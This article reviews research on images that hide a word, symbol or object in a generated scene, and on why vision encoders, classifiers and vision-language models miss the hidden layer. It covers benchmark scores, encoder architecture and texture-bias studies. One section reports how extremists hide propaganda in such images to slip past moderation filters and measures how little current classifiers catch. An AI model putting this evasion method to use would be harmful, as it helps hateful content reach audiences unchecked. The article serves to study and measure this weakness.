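# Why image classifiers' vision encoders register surface detail and miss hidden content

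## Two layers in one image, and what a vision encoder does

Some pictures show one thing up close and another from a distance. A widely shared AI-generated image shows a crowd in smart clothes on a city street after dark. When the image is shrunk to a thumbnail, the light and dark areas of the clothing form the word OBEY. The street is the surface scene, the term *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses for the ordinary picture a viewer notices first. The word is the hidden layer, meaning content such as a word, symbol or object that the scene's large-scale arrangement forms.

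People can usually see the hidden layer, though not always at first look. Qu and colleagues, who were testing content moderation, had three annotators sort 1,860 generated pictures. The annotators spotted the second content at once in 1,031 pictures, needed a blurred or shrunken copy for another 540, and could not make it out properly in the remaining 289. The researchers then dropped those 289, so human success on the final set partly reflects how the pictures were selected. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed that people viewing a similar set also noticed the fine background first, then saw the characters when they squinted or moved back.

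Software mostly misses them. In the same test, people read 99.0 percent of the characters in realistic scenes, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read 3.3 percent. GPT-5.2 is a vision-language model (VLM), which joins a vision encoder to a language model and answers questions about images. The vision encoder turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. An image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, also starts with a vision encoder. Several research groups trace the failure to the encoder. To judge whether they are right, one needs to know in what sense the word is "in" the picture and what an encoder does with a picture.

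### Coarse and fine in the same picture

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. One cycle is a swing from light to dark and back, so a picture of five broad dark stripes on a pale background has a frequency of about five cycles per image, while the weave of a tweed jacket may have hundreds. Any picture is a sum of waves of different frequencies, which a computer can separate. A low-pass filter, such as a blur, keeps the low frequencies, which carry large shapes, and a high-pass filter keeps the high frequencies, which carry edges and texture.

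Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, used this to put two pictures into one. They took the low frequencies of a first picture and the high frequencies of a second and added them:

H = I₁·G₁ + I₂·(1 − G₂)

Here I₁ and I₂ are the two pictures written as sums of waves, G₁ is a low-pass filter, and 1 − G₂ keeps what a second low-pass filter, G₂, would remove. One of their hybrids looks like a bicycle up close and a motorcycle from across the room. At reading distance the motorcycle is still there, but its blurred shape looks like shadows around the bicycle.

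Distance changes which picture a viewer sees because the eye can resolve only a limited number of cycles per degree of the visual field. Suppose an image fills ten degrees of that field. A fine pattern of 100 cycles per image then has 10 cycles per degree, which is easy to see. At six times the distance, the image fills less than two degrees and the same pattern has 60 cycles per degree, about the limit of sharp sight, so it disappears. A coarse shape of five cycles per image goes from half a cycle per degree to three and remains clearly visible.

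Which layer people see also depends on how long they look and what they are asked to judge. Oliva and colleagues recount earlier experiments by Schyns and Oliva in which people who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds named the coarse picture, while at 150 milliseconds they named the fine one. When hybrid faces were on screen for 50 milliseconds, people judging emotion went by the coarse face, while people judging gender used the coarse and fine faces about equally often. No participants in either experiment reported that the picture had a second interpretation. People can therefore overlook one of two layers, as models do, but they can also look again in a different way, which a model that processes the image once, in a fixed way, cannot do.

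Image generators can now fit a scene around a supplied pattern, so that the scene's shadows, clothes or foliage form it. Unlike a hybrid, which adds two finished pictures together, the OBEY image shows one coherent street whose lighting forms letters. The frequency account still roughly holds. Tu and colleagues compared the spectra of their two-layer images with those of the same characters on plain white. The two-layer images had much more energy in the middle and high bands, which came from the backgrounds. The characters sat mostly in the lower bands, but how low depends on their size. A row of eight small digits has finer strokes than a single large digit, so a blur that brings out the large digit can wipe out the row.

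### Two kinds of concealment that work differently

Steganography also puts a message into an ordinary-looking picture, but the message is meant to stay invisible to every viewer. A simple method changes the last binary digit of each pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 255, that moves the brightness by at most one step, which is too little to notice, so only software designed to check those digits can read the message. Squinting doesn't reveal it. Shrinking a picture brings out a hidden layer, but it usually destroys a steganographic message because the new pixels are averages of the old ones.

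Adversarial noise is closer to the subject because it also makes people and classifiers disagree about an image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l, so that f(x + r) = l. They found changes that people could hardly see for every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The changes have to be calculated, because random noise is far less harmful. When the researchers covered handwritten digits with so much random noise that people could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right. It got none right after much fainter changes calculated against it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still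 uses the same definition, starting from two pictures that look identical to a person but get different answers from a network.

A two-layer image reverses this. The person sees something extra and the model's answer stays the same. Nobody needs access to the model, or any calculation against it, to make such an image. And the answer is usually not false: a classifier that files the OBEY picture under "street" is right about the surface scene. Its error is an omission. (Someone may of course use a two-layer image to slip past a moderation system, which is the case that worries Qu and colleagues. That is a hostile purpose, and the mechanism is still a different one.)

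### From pixels to an embedding

An image reaches the encoder as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Many encoders first resize it to a fixed square, commonly 224 pixels on a side, which makes about 150,000 numbers. Resizing discards some of the finest detail but keeps broad shapes, so a large hidden word survives this step, and any loss happens later in the model.

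A convolutional network, the usual design until about 2020, slides small filters over the image's grid of pixels. Each filter is a square of weights, often three pixels by three. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. One filter might produce high values along vertical edges. The next layer applies its own filters to those grids, so each of its numbers depends on a somewhat larger piece of the image. In the later stages of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, the grid shrinks from 28 × 28 positions to 14 × 14 and then 7 × 7, while the count of numbers at each position grows from 512 to 2,048. The network then averages the last grid into a single vector, called the embedding. Such a network can detect a word that spans the whole picture only in its late layers, where each position covers enough of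 the image, and only if the earlier layers' local summaries have preserved the word's shape. Networks of this type also tend to classify by surface pattern when pattern and outline disagree, which researchers call texture bias.

The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, drops most of this built-in locality. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into HW/P² square patches of side P, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The model multiplies the 768 pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get one vector, called a token, and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position in the image. It also adds one token that contains no pixels, the class token, whose final state serves as the summary of the whole image. A hidden letter a quarter as wide as the image is three or four patches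 wide, so no single patch contains it, and its shape appears only in the relations between patches.

Attention relates the tokens to one another. The model computes three vectors from each token, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with every token's key, uses the softmax function to convert the results into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values according to those weights. The update is softmax(qkᵀ/√d)·v, where d is the number of entries in the query. A patch in one corner can therefore draw on a patch in the opposite corner in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads (parallel copies of the operation) in their models' lowest layers attended to most of the image, while others attended to nearby patches. So the architecture allows the model to connect the strokes of a large letter from the first layer,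 but training may not teach it to do so.

Classifiers and VLMs use the encoder's output differently. A classifier adds a head, often a single layer that multiplies the embedding by a matrix and returns a score for each category. If no category corresponds to the hidden word, the head cannot output it, even if the embedding represents it clearly. A VLM usually passes the encoder's vectors, often one per patch, through a small connecting network into a language model, which processes them together with the question and writes an answer.

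### CLIP, frozen encoders and probes

Much of the research on two-layer images concerns CLIP, a family of encoders that Radford, Kim and colleagues presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for text and one for images (a convolutional network in some versions, a vision transformer in others). Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way, between every image and every text. It then adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. With their batch size of 32,768, each step includes over a billion false pairs.

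The trained model can classify an image without any further examples by embedding the name of each category as text and picking the name whose vector is closest to the image's. For the OBEY picture, this means comparing "a city street at night" with "the word obey". The closer name shows which content dominates the embedding, but the other content may still be present.

CLIP dates from 2021 but still matters because developers kept building on it. Qu and colleagues found its vision transformer in the moderation classifier Q16 and in the LLaVA and CogVLM families of VLMs. Tu and colleagues say that most VLMs use an encoder of this type. Makers of closed commercial models rarely publish such details, so conclusions drawn from CLIP are less certain for those models.

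Developers who reuse an encoder often freeze it, which means they leave its weights unchanged and train only the later parts of the model. No amount of training in those parts can recover information that the frozen encoder discards.

Freezing an encoder also lets researchers measure what information it keeps. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the output of individual layers without letting that training change the network. To test for hidden words, one would collect embeddings of many two-layer images, train a probe to tell which word each contains, and try it on images not used in training. Radford and colleagues give a reason to use a linear classifier instead of retraining the whole encoder on the new task. Retraining can make up for what the encoder had failed to learn before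 and so hide the failure, while a linear classifier has too little flexibility to do this.

Because the probe is so simple, it can miss information that is present, as another result of Alain and Bengio's shows. They trained probes at different points along ResNet-50 to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. The probe on the raw input was wrong 99 percent of the time, and the probe on the last block 31 percent. The layers in between had added no information about the photograph, since they had nothing else to work from, but had rearranged it into a form that a linear classifier can use. So a probe that succeeds shows that the content is there and easy to read, but a probe that fails doesn't show whether the content is missing or just in a form the probe can't use.

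### Where the hidden layer could be lost

A model that answers only "a busy street" may have lost the word OBEY at any of three points. One is the encoder, which may not keep the word. In that case, the same street with a different word in it would give practically the same embedding, and neither a better language model nor a cleverer question would help. Alain and Bengio cite the theorem behind this, the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Here X is the hidden word, Y is the embedding and Z is the model's answer, so the answer cannot reveal more about the word than the embedding does.

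The encoder may instead keep the word weakly, so that changing the word shifts the embedding slightly, and far less than changing the street does. CLIP's text matching would then favour the street nearly every time. A probe would do better than chance but make many mistakes, though it might improve with more examples. Weak retention can be hard to tell from complete loss, because a small test set or too simple a probe can hide a faint trace.

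The last possibility is that the encoder preserves the word but the later stages don't use it. A probe would reliably recover the word from the same vectors that lead the full system to answer "a busy street". The cause might be a classifier head without a suitable category, a connecting network that discards part of its input, or a language model whose training rewarded descriptions of the obvious scene. In this case, the encoder could stay frozen while the parts that read its output are retrained.

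## How often current systems miss the hidden layer

A model might describe only the street because it can't read that word in any picture, or because the question didn't tell it to look for a second layer. Before attributing the failure to the vision encoder, we need to know how often models miss the hidden layer when they can name the same thing in plain view and the question tells them to look for it. Five sets of test images, published between 2024 and 2026, help measure this, some better than others.

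### The same characters in plain view and in a scene

The most careful comparison is IlluChar, the test that produced GPT-5.2's 3.3 percent figure. Tu and colleagues began with 512 clean images of black characters on white. Of these, 232 show one large character: a digit, a letter or one of 170 common Chinese characters. The others show words or longer strings in smaller type. The researchers hid each image in five kinds of noise, which are patterns such as stripes or random dots that depict nothing. They also hid many of the images in realistic scenes, such as a winter valley. They discarded the 5.5 percent of results in which the generator had destroyed the character, leaving 3,613 two-layer images.

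The question gives a substantial hint by stating that the image contains, for example, a number and asking what the number is. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the whole string. A program compared the texts and passed unclear cases to GPT-4o. The researchers checked 1,000 of these verdicts by hand and found five mistakes. Ten people also answered the questions, with no time limit. The table gives the percentage of images that each model and the group of people read correctly.

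| | Clean | Noise, all sizes | Noise, large | Noise, medium | Noise, small | Realistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 16.7 | 0.6 | 11.4 | 48.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 20.0 | 0.9 | 16.4 | 55.4 | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3 | 28.5 | 1.3 | 26.3 | 75.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 26.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 25.8 | 1.7 | 17.1 | 74.4 | 5.2 |
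| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| People | not tested | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

GPT-5.2 read 89.1 percent of the clean characters (first column), but only 9.3 percent of those in noise and 3.3 percent of those in realistic scenes, so unfamiliarity with the characters can't be the main cause of the misses. No model read more than 5.2 percent in realistic scenes, although all of them had been told that there was something to find.

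When the same ten people saw each image for only one second, their score fell to 60.0 percent. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that people need a moment to squint or move back. Even with one second, the participants read about twice as many characters as the best model did in noise, and more than ten times as many as any model did in realistic scenes.

In the noise columns, most of the models missed large characters more often than small ones, the opposite of what happens with poor eyesight. Large means at least 600 pixels across in a 1,000-pixel image, and small means at most 150. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 74.4 percent of the small strings and 1.7 percent of the large characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the exception because it read almost nothing at any size.

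The large and small groups differ in content as well as size. Nearly three quarters of the large characters are Chinese, while the small group contains strings such as eight-digit numbers. Even on plain white, GPT-5.2 read only 77.2 percent of the large characters, against 98.6 percent of the small strings, so some of its difficulty is with the characters themselves. That can't account for most of the gap, since GLM-4.5V read 93.1 percent of the large characters on white but only 1.3 percent in noise. The effect of size is weak in realistic scenes, since scores are low throughout and only 75 of those images have small characters.

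### Hidden words and objects

Single characters are a demanding test, because a slightly wrong reading turns a 6 into an 8. Models might do better with a cat or a face, where a rough impression is enough. Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tested this in *SemVink* with HC-Bench, 112 images that each hide a word or an object in a realistic scene. Half of the 56 words use the Latin alphabet, and the rest use Chinese characters or other scripts. The 56 objects belong to seven classes, including faces, animals and vehicles. Half of the content is common (a dog, a bed) and half is rare (a Tyrannosaurus, Cologne cathedral).

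The researchers asked eleven VLMs what an image showed and whether it contained anything hidden. Models had to give a hidden word exactly, but only the general category of a hidden object, such as "face" for a portrait of a particular person. Nine models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified none of the hidden words, and the two sizes of Qwen2-VL identified one each. Grok 3 identified the most hidden objects, three out of 56 (5.36 percent), and eight models identified none.

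(One version of the abstract gives the size of HC-Bench as more than 1,200 images. The paper has 112, and so does Li and colleagues' poster. The scores fit the smaller number: 1.78, 3.57 and 5.36 percent are one, two and three images out of 56.)

A score of zero on 56 images is only a rough estimate. A model that could read one hidden word in twenty would have about a 6 percent chance of missing all 56. The researchers also report no measured human score. They adjusted the image generator until people could see the hidden content, which is weaker evidence of human performance than a count of correct answers.

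Tests of different models on HiddenText, a set of 150 images, gave similar results. HiddenText is part of the Turing Eye Test, which Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, designed around tasks that are easy to check by looking and hard to put into words. Each image looks like text when small and like detailed scenes when magnified. None of the fifteen models tested, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, read the text in any image on the first attempt.

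Gao and colleagues then gave every model 32 attempts per image and counted the image as solved if any attempt was right. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved, and it solved one image out of 150. If the encoder passed even a weak trace of the word to the language model, we might expect an occasional right answer. But the test can't show whether the encoder keeps such a trace, because a model with a strong tendency to describe the obvious scene could do so in all 32 attempts anyway.

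### Hints, instructions and examples

People who miss a hidden picture often find it as soon as someone tells them what it is. Li and colleagues tested whether this also helps models. When a model failed the open question, they named the hidden content and asked whether it was there, for example, "Is there a cat silhouette in this image?" A model that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent. Mistral's model did best on objects, confirming six of 56 (10.71 percent), and the larger Qwen2-VL did best on words, confirming three. Six models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never confirmed the hidden content.

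The few successes are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues didn't ask about cats in images that had no cat, so the results don't show whether Mistral's model detected the six objects or just agreed that they were there. The failures are clearer, because agreeing would have been enough to be marked correct.

Telling the models how to look at the images also made little difference. Li and colleagues told them to adjust the contrast and to zoom in or out, but the only change was that the larger Qwen2-VL identified one more object. Tu and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that told the model to imagine squinting, ignore fine detail and picture the image from far away. GPT-5.2's score rose from 9.3 to 9.6 percent in noise and from 3.3 to 4.2 percent in realistic scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse in noise and slightly better in realistic scenes.

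Gao and colleagues think the model discards the word before it begins to reason, so an instruction to squint changes what it writes about the image but not the vectors it works with. The prompt results fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the vectors contained the word in a form the language model had never learned to use. Shrinking or blurring the image has a far larger effect than any wording of the prompt.

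Showing models worked examples helped little more than giving them instructions. Li and colleagues gave eleven models two-layer images with shrunken versions and the right answers. Mistral's model then found three objects instead of none, while the other ten models' scores barely changed. On HiddenText, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Seed-1.6 still scored zero after seeing three solved examples. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, given the same examples, solved three of 150 images, and only when it had 32 attempts at each.

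### Larger and newer models

A larger language model doesn't seem to help much with hidden characters. Tu and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3-VL on IlluChar, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Accuracy on clean characters rose from 83.6 to 97.7 percent. In realistic scenes, the smallest model read 3.4 percent of the characters and the largest read 4.4 percent, while the 30-billion model did worst at 2.4 percent. In noise, scores ranged from 15.4 to 27.0 percent and did not rise steadily with size.

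Progress over time is harder to measure because the test images keep changing. The oldest of the five sets comes from *Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now outdated. The researchers hid digits, clothing and animals in scenes and asked the model to pick one of ten classes or answer that nothing was hidden. Guessing gives about 9 percent. GPT-4o scored 37.5 percent on digits, 16.7 on clothing and 34.9 on animals, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored lower on all three. For each category, three people judged a tenth of the images. They scored 96.7 percent on digits, 93.0 on animals and only 74.6 on clothing, so people find some two-layer images hard too.

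These model scores are well above those in HC-Bench, partly because choosing from a list is easier than answering freely. When Rostamkhani and colleagues asked GPT-4o to read three to five hidden characters without a list, its character error rate was 169 percent, against 13 percent for people. That rate is the number of corrections needed divided by the number of characters in the true answer, so it can exceed 100 percent when a model writes many characters that aren't there.

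Some of the low scores come from models that hardly responded to the picture. LLaVA-1.5 got 9.0 percent on the hidden digits, and its precision and recall are those of a model that gives the same answer to every image. CLIP, which has no language model behind it, did surprisingly well. It identified 42.6 percent of the hidden animals, more than GPT-4o or any other model in the test. LLaVA-1.5, which also takes its image vectors from a version of CLIP, scored 13.9 percent on the same animals, although both systems had recognised every animal in plain view. The two versions of CLIP differ in size and patch size, so this is only tentative evidence that some hidden content gets through an encoder and the later stages then fail to use it.

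Tu and colleagues later tested Qwen3-VL-8B on images from this older collection. It identified 34.0 percent of the animals, 8.5 percent of the clothing and 22.0 percent of the digits. About a year earlier, GPT-4o had done about as well on animals and better on clothing and digits. This comparison is a poor measure of progress because Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model and Tu and colleagues worded the question differently, but the old images had clearly not become easy.

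IlluChar includes the newest models tested in any of the five benchmarks, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the benchmarks covers a model released since mid-2026, so the miss rates of the newest systems are unknown. A change in how a system handles images could affect miss rates more than another increase in size. Gao and colleagues point out that some models, such as OpenAI's o3, can call outside tools to process an image while they work on an answer. Such a model could shrink the picture and examine it again, but the scores above don't show how often a model would do this unprompted.

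### What moderation systems catch

Extremists have exploited this failure. ADL, an American organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism, reports in *Propaganda for Fun* that users of the message board 4chan began encouraging one another around September 2023 to hide propaganda in generated scenes. Similar images appeared on Telegram, X, TikTok and Instagram. In April 2024 a white supremacist group rented billboards near Detroit, and one appeared to have extremist imagery hidden in a mountain range. The billboard company said the messages had been discreet enough to get past its filters. ADL notes that text inside an image is harder for software to detect than text in a post, so a hidden threat may reach its audience without a moderator noticing.

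Qu and colleagues measured how often automatic moderation catches hateful messages hidden in images. Their 1,571 images hide 62 messages, 23 phrases and 39 symbols, in scenes based on 30 descriptions. They tested six moderation classifiers and nine VLMs on these images and on the 62 messages in plain view. The best classifier, the open-source Q16, flagged 69.6 percent of the plain phrases and 84.6 percent of the plain symbols, but 20.9 percent of the hidden phrases and 24.5 percent of the hidden symbols.

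The other classifiers caught almost none of the hidden content, but hiding it doesn't always explain the misses. OpenAI's moderation model flagged only one of the 23 plain phrases and one of the 39 plain symbols, so its detection rate had little room to fall when the same content was hidden. Microsoft's multimodal service provides clearer evidence that hiding content matters, because it flagged 43.6 percent of the plain symbols and 0.2 percent of the hidden ones.

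VLMs were generally much better at detecting plain messages but no better at detecting hidden ones. GPT-4o flagged all 62 plain messages, but this is less impressive because the researchers had used GPT-4o to decide which messages were hateful enough to include. It flagged 2.3 percent of the hidden phrases and 3.2 percent of the hidden symbols, averaged over three yes-or-no questions, two of which told the model to look for hidden patterns. Even among images whose message human annotators had spotted at once, GPT-4o flagged only about one in twenty.

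LLaVA-Next had the highest VLM scores on unaltered two-layer images, flagging 10.2 percent of the hidden phrases and 9.0 percent of the hidden symbols when given a step-by-step prompt to imagine blurring and shrinking the image. Most of these were probably not real detections, because when the researchers asked the same model what the hidden message was, it correctly identified 1.5 percent of the phrases and 0.2 percent of the symbols. The step-by-step prompt mostly lowered the other models' scores.

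A model might also recognise a hateful symbol but avoid mentioning it. Reluctance to discuss hate wouldn't stop a model from reporting a digit, so Qu and colleagues hid digits in 260 further images and asked the VLMs what they could see. Google's Gemini 2 scored highest, at 9.5 percent, and GPT-4o scored 7.4 percent.

What Qu and colleagues call accuracy needs some care. All 1,571 images are hateful, and the score is the share of them that a system flags:

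accuracy = hateful images flagged / all hateful images

The share of hateful images that a system flags is usually called recall. It doesn't account for false alarms, so a system that flagged every image would score 100 percent. Judging a moderation tool also requires harmless two-layer images and a measure such as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful images flagged and the share of harmless images not flagged. Q16 flagged 24.5 percent of the hidden symbols. If it never flagged a harmless image, its balanced accuracy would be about 62 percent. If it flagged a fifth of the harmless images, its balanced accuracy would be about 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

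Q16 may be responding mostly to something other than the hidden symbols. It flagged 25.8 percent of the symbols that annotators saw immediately and 19.0 percent of those they saw only in a blurred or shrunken copy. GPT-4o's rate fell from 4.0 percent to zero between the same two groups. If Q16 were responding mainly to the hidden symbols, its rate would probably have fallen more steeply too. Its developers trained it to separate morally negative pictures from positive ones, so a bleak surface scene, such as a ruined building, may sometimes be enough to trigger a flag.

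## Texture and shape in convolutional networks

To read the word OBEY hidden in a street scene, an encoder has to register how light and dark areas are arranged across the whole picture. Well before anyone generated two-layer images, researchers had evidence that classifiers do this poorly. Most of that evidence comes from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet between 2012 and 2015. These networks are now outdated, but researchers have examined them more closely than almost any other encoder and still use the tests devised for them.

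Ordinary photographs are a poor test of whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, because shape and surface go together in them. A cat has a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the network used. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, reported that sensitivity to shape emerged from training on such photographs. A common view at the time was that these networks recognise objects by shape, much as people do.

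### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 classes of animals, vehicles and everyday objects, and 48 texture images, three per class. An elephant texture was a close-up of skin. Bottles have no typical surface, so a bottle texture showed many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only source images that all four networks classified correctly.

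A technique called style transfer then combined an object photograph with a texture image. It uses a trained convolutional network, whose responses at each position describe the photograph's layout. Statistics of which responses occur together, regardless of position, describe the texture. The program adjusts a new picture until it matches the photograph's layout and the texture image's statistics, which might produce a cat covered in elephant skin.

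The researchers made five such images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of classes, 1,280 in all. The analysis leaves out the 80 images in which both cues came from the same class and so did not conflict. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers converted ImageNet's 1,000 categories into the 16 classes, so "tabby cat" counted as cat.

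For each image, only two answers count towards the score. For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" is the shape answer and "elephant" is the texture answer.

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network gives 240 shape answers, 720 texture answers and 240 answers that match neither cue. Its shape share is 240/960, or 25 percent. A network that gives 24 shape answers, 72 texture answers and 1,104 that match neither has the same shape share, although 92 percent of its answers match neither cue. If further training cuts the first network's texture answers from 720 to 240 and leaves its shape answers at 240, its shape share doubles to 50 percent, even though it recognises no more shapes than before.

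People had a shape share of 95.9 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet have a strong texture bias, whereas people favour shape. When the researchers told a new group to ignore the shapes and name the textures, the participants still leaned clearly towards shape.

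The networks' preference was less stable. Their texture bias was weaker in another control experiment, where the researchers cut the texture images to the outlines of objects and left the background white. The bias also depends on training, since a ResNet-50 that the researchers retrained on stylised photographs reached a shape share of 81 percent.

The formula has outlasted the networks. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) still uses it to compare models.

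### How far small patches go

A network may not need to learn shapes if small pieces of a photograph are enough to identify the object. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how well a network can classify images from such pieces alone. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so that each position in the last grid depended on only a small square of the image. The resulting network, BagNet, scores every category for each square and averages the scores over the image. The average does not depend on where the squares are in the image.

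A BagNet using squares of 17 × 17 pixels, each just over half a percent of a standard 224-pixel image, had the right category among its five best guesses for 80.5 percent of ImageNet photographs, which matches AlexNet. With 33-pixel squares, the figure was 87.6 percent, against 92.9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50 in Geirhos and colleagues' comparison. The most informative squares were sometimes odd. For example, BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

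Recognising ImageNet's categories therefore requires very little information about large-scale shape. An ordinary network could still use that information, since it isn't limited to small squares. To test whether it does, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a program that preserves local features but destroys the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, while people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. The comparison favours the network somewhat, because the program preserves the kind of features that such networks compute. The program also doesn't work properly with ResNets.

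A different experiment covered more networks. Brendel and Bethge masked several separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If each patch contributes to the answer independently of the others, the separate losses add up to the joint loss:

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σδᵢ) = Σ[ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

Here x is the image, each δᵢ is the change that masks one patch, and ℓ is the network's score for a category. The equation holds exactly for a BagNet if the patches are far enough apart. Such a network would give five loose wheels a higher score for "bicycle" than an actual bicycle. The equation held approximately for VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated from it more, so they combine distant parts to some extent.

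A BagNet would have great difficulty recognizing hidden content such as a large letter. L and T each consist of one upright and one horizontal stroke, so if the letter fills most of the picture, nearly all the 33-pixel squares look alike for L and T, and averaging discards the arrangement that distinguishes them.

### Local contours without the overall outline

Besides texture, a small square of an image can also contain a piece of an object's outline, such as the curve of a cup handle or the tip of a beak. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) investigated whether networks use these pieces and whether they also use the whole outline. They tested VGG-19, and in some experiments AlexNet, on pictures of objects without their normal surfaces.

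They began by filling 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape in five pictures, the texture in four and neither in the other 31. The shape share of 56 percent is therefore based on only nine pictures. A later paper by the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, overstates the result by saying that the networks classified by texture. VGG-19 gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label in 23 pictures and a lower one in 17. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals.

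Neither network's first choice was right for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings, though people recognised all of them easily. VGG-19 did better on plain black silhouettes, with the right label among its five best guesses for 20 of 40. That fell to seven when the same figures were white on black. For a bear whose outline consisted mostly of straight lines, the network's guesses included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which share straight edges with the drawing but not its overall form.

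Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks use local shape (contours and parts that can be recognised within a small region) but not configural shape (the arrangement of parts across the whole figure). To test this, they made two altered versions of each of six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. In one version, they rearranged the parts, which kept most local contours but destroyed the overall outline. In the other, they made the edges jagged, which disrupted the local contours but kept the overall outline.

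| | VGG-19, right label in top five | People, one second | People, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Jagged edges | 0 of 6 | 91.7% | 96.7% |

The contrast with people is striking, but six silhouettes are too few to support the paper's conclusion that these networks have "no access to global object shapes". On average, VGG-19 gave the right label 2.26 times as much probability for the intact silhouettes as for the rearranged ones. Some of that drop may come from contours damaged by the rearrangement, and some may be a weak effect of the arrangement itself. Baker and colleagues also recognise that a network might contain shape information that stronger cues outweigh when it picks a label. Their experiments can't rule this out because they measure only the network's output.

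The jagged edges add fine detail that resembles fur, and VGG-19's guesses for these figures often included curly-haired dogs. Another possible explanation, then, is that the detail pulled the answers towards dogs, regardless of what the network had registered of the outline. The surface scene in a two-layer image could have a similar effect.

### The challenge of 2025

By 2025 texture bias was a standard account of how these networks differ from people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that this account rests on a flawed test, because the test forces a choice between shape and texture. If a network labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", the answer shows which cue was stronger in that picture, but not how much the network depends on texture in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree. The test also leaves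 out colour.

They raised three more specific objections. The texture images contain more than texture, since a picture of many chairs also has the colours and contours of chairs. Style transfer spreads the texture over both the object and the background, so a network that adds up local evidence gets more evidence for the texture class. Finally, the icons people clicked were small silhouettes, which may have steered undecided participants towards shape.

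In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, the networks' texture bias weakened when the texture filled only the object, which supports the objection about the background. The icons probably matter less, because a nudge to undecided participants could hardly explain a shape share of 95.9 percent.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of the 16 classes. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

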